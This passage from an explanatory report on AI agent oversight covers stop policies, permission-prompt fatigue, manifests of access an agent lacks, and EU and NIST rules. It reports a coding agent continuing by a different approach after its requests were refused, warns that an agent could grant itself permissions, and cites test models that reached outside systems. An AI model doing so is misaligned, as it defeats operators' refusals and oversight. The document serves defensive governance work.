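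NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding on responses to defined scenarios in advance and building the infrastructure to enforce them automatically. The invoice assistant's operators could assign a response to each absence:

- **Write or delete files, or run commands:** block the action and pause the session.
- **Contact other hosts:** block all outside traffic and pause every session.
- **Read credentials or send mail:** stop the assistant and revoke its access token.

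Revoking the assistant's token also stops the reporting program if the two still share one. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises drawing up a decision tree beforehand that covers what a company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Drawing one up here would give the operators another reason to issue separate tokens.

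Poor logs make stops more disruptive. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may end up suspending entire systems if they cannot determine the scope of an incident. If the operators can link the connection to one library, they can disable only PDF reading and let the assistant keep processing invoices in other formats.

Blocking a single action may not be enough, because agents look for other ways to finish a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A manifest entry such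 as "cannot send mail" already covers every way of sending mail, but the software enforcing it may recognise only some of them. Pausing the session after a blocked attempt gives somebody time to check the others.

### Asking a person each time

Operators may be tempted to ask a person to approve each undeclared action, which costs less than stopping the agent and seems safer than letting it continue. People get used to such requests, though. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

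| Response to permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The respondents volunteered for the study and described their own behaviour, so the study probably understates the problem. Several interviewees also blamed deadlines, and one complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

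Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval. They also describe a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked even less overreach than asking about each action or having a model review it. This may be because participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision.

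A stopping policy that relies mostly on asking the user would probably fail in the same way. For the most serious absences, the written policy should require the system to stop, with no button for continuing. The last two rows of the table suggest that people can still judge an occasional, specific warning, so less serious mismatches can go to a person as long as they are rare. The need to keep them rare is another reason to correct the causes of false alarms, which can easily outnumber genuine ones.

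### Keeping an accident from becoming a permission

The easiest way to clear a mismatch is to add the action to the manifest. If the operators declare the font server, the next comparison will show no mismatch. But this would turn a firewall rule meant for another program into a standing permission for the assistant, without anyone considering whether the assistant needs it. If an attacker later took over the font server, the assistant's connections to it would still match the manifest. The update command in *capcheck* makes this mistake easy to make.

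Software that learns permissions from past approvals can do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

The remedy is to separate explaining what happened from deciding what to allow. An investigator may close a mismatch by correcting the mapping, removing the access, or pointing to a grant that somebody else has approved. Until then, the manifest still lists the access as absent and marks that entry as failed. A request for a grant should state the action, the resource, the reason and an expiry date. The person whose work is blocked should not be the one who approves it.

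The agent should not be the approver either. Lagonsin reports that 26% of organisations in the Illumio survey were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power could resolve a mismatch in its own access by granting itself the permission, unless the operators bar it from changing permissions for itself and any agent it controls.

Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer for the limits on the agent, including how quickly people can stop it. This division is sensible because the head of payments can best judge whether the assistant needs to display unusual fonts, while the security team can best judge the risk of a new connection. If they disagree, the access should stay off. Nandakumara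 also says that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". An expiry date on every grant of access helps, because the access then ends unless somebody argues for keeping it.

After the investigation, the assistant's entry might read:

```yaml
contact_other_hosts:
  status: "absent; disproved 2026-12-04; restored 2026-12-05"
  cause: "firewall rule for another program; PDF library downloads fonts"
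  access: "firewall rule narrowed; download code removed"
  grant: "fonts.example requested by payments; refused by security"
  retested: "all six absences, 2026-12-05, before restart"
```

The operators retest all six absences because whatever the open connection let in may have changed something else. The ten practices listed by NIST, NSA and CISA also include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume activity. If the investigation led to a new model or new instructions, the operators also need to retest any claim about what the model cannot do.

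### What the EU and NIST require

The EU's AI Act requires records of several things that would help with such an investigation, but mainly for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. As adopted in 2024, the Act obliges the provider of such a system to:

- document how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant changes made over its lifetime;
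- design it to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications;
- state its capabilities and the limitations of its performance in the instructions for use;
- let people oversee it and interrupt it safely.

Providers and the organisations using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A new tool could count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance. "Limitations of performance" refers to matters such as accuracy and foreseeable errors. None of these provisions requires a list of the tools, hosts or accounts that the system cannot use.

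The duties also don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under this regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems in the Act's third annex apply from 2 December 2027. That annex covers uses such as employment and credit. The invoice assistant would probably never fall under these requirements, because the annex doesn't list checking invoices.

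The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary and applies to the companies that develop them. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should report a model's abilities and affordances to the EU's AI Office, and update the report when these change materially, for instance when the model gains tools. A developer may also have to argue that a model remains below a dangerous level of ability, which is the code's closest equivalent to a claim of absence. The code has no provision for recording the access that a deployed agent lacks.

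In the United States, the *Key Practices* come closest to the procedures described here. They recommend limiting agents' access to what their tasks need, listing permitted network destinations, stating clear limits in agents' instructions, and mapping the channels through which agents could communicate without authorisation. An operator who followed all of these recommendations would have most of the material for a record of absence. But the practices are voluntary, although NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" organisations to adopt them.

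NIST is also preparing *overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. One volume will cover single agents and groups of agents. As of January 2026, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. The catalogue already includes controls for keeping an inventory of components, reviewing changes, and listing prohibited functions and services, but that last control doesn't require anyone to show that the prohibited actions are impossible. The overlays will be optional as well, since NIST tells organisations to use "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

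### Whether to require a record of absences

None of the rules described above would therefore have required Anthropic or Irregular to write down, test and sign the claim that the July test environments had no internet access. This is the best argument for such a requirement, because the safety of outside systems depended on that claim, and a duty to record a test and its date would have prompted somebody to try a connection.

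Voluntary practice also seems to lag behind what people believe. In the Illumio survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permissions, the least popular option, as one of their two main controls. A requirement could help where everyone accepts the need for limits but nobody wants to be the first to slow down a useful agent.

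How much work the record takes depends on what it has to contain. A person can write a manifest for one tool server in under half an hour, and once somebody has written a connection test, a computer can repeat it every morning. Testing a claim about a model's own abilities takes far more work, since it can require hundreds of trials. A law that required both would probably produce many unsupported statements about abilities.

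The more serious objection is that a mandatory form could give false assurance. It could easily become as unreliable as the tool lists in published agent skills, with companies copying "no internet access" from a template and managers treating the signed form as proof. Regulators could reduce this risk by accepting a claim that a system lacks access only with the test that supports it. They could also let companies write "not tested" without a penalty, because companies would guess if they could be fined for admitting a gap.

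A published record could also help attackers. An intruder who read the invoice assistant's manifest would learn that mail depends on a single account right and that the password scanner recognises only certain formats. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system's protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. That is a good reason not to rely on keeping the manifest secret, but it doesn't mean a company should publish a list of its untested entries. The company can keep the record private and show it to an auditor, or to a regulator after an incident.

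The case for a narrow duty looks stronger than the case against it. The duty would apply to agents that handle private data or could affect other people's systems. It would cover only the few things these agents must be unable to do to be safe, each with a test, a date and a named owner. If this duty had existed in 2026, the companies hit by the test models could have asked for the entry on internet access and seen whether anyone had checked it.
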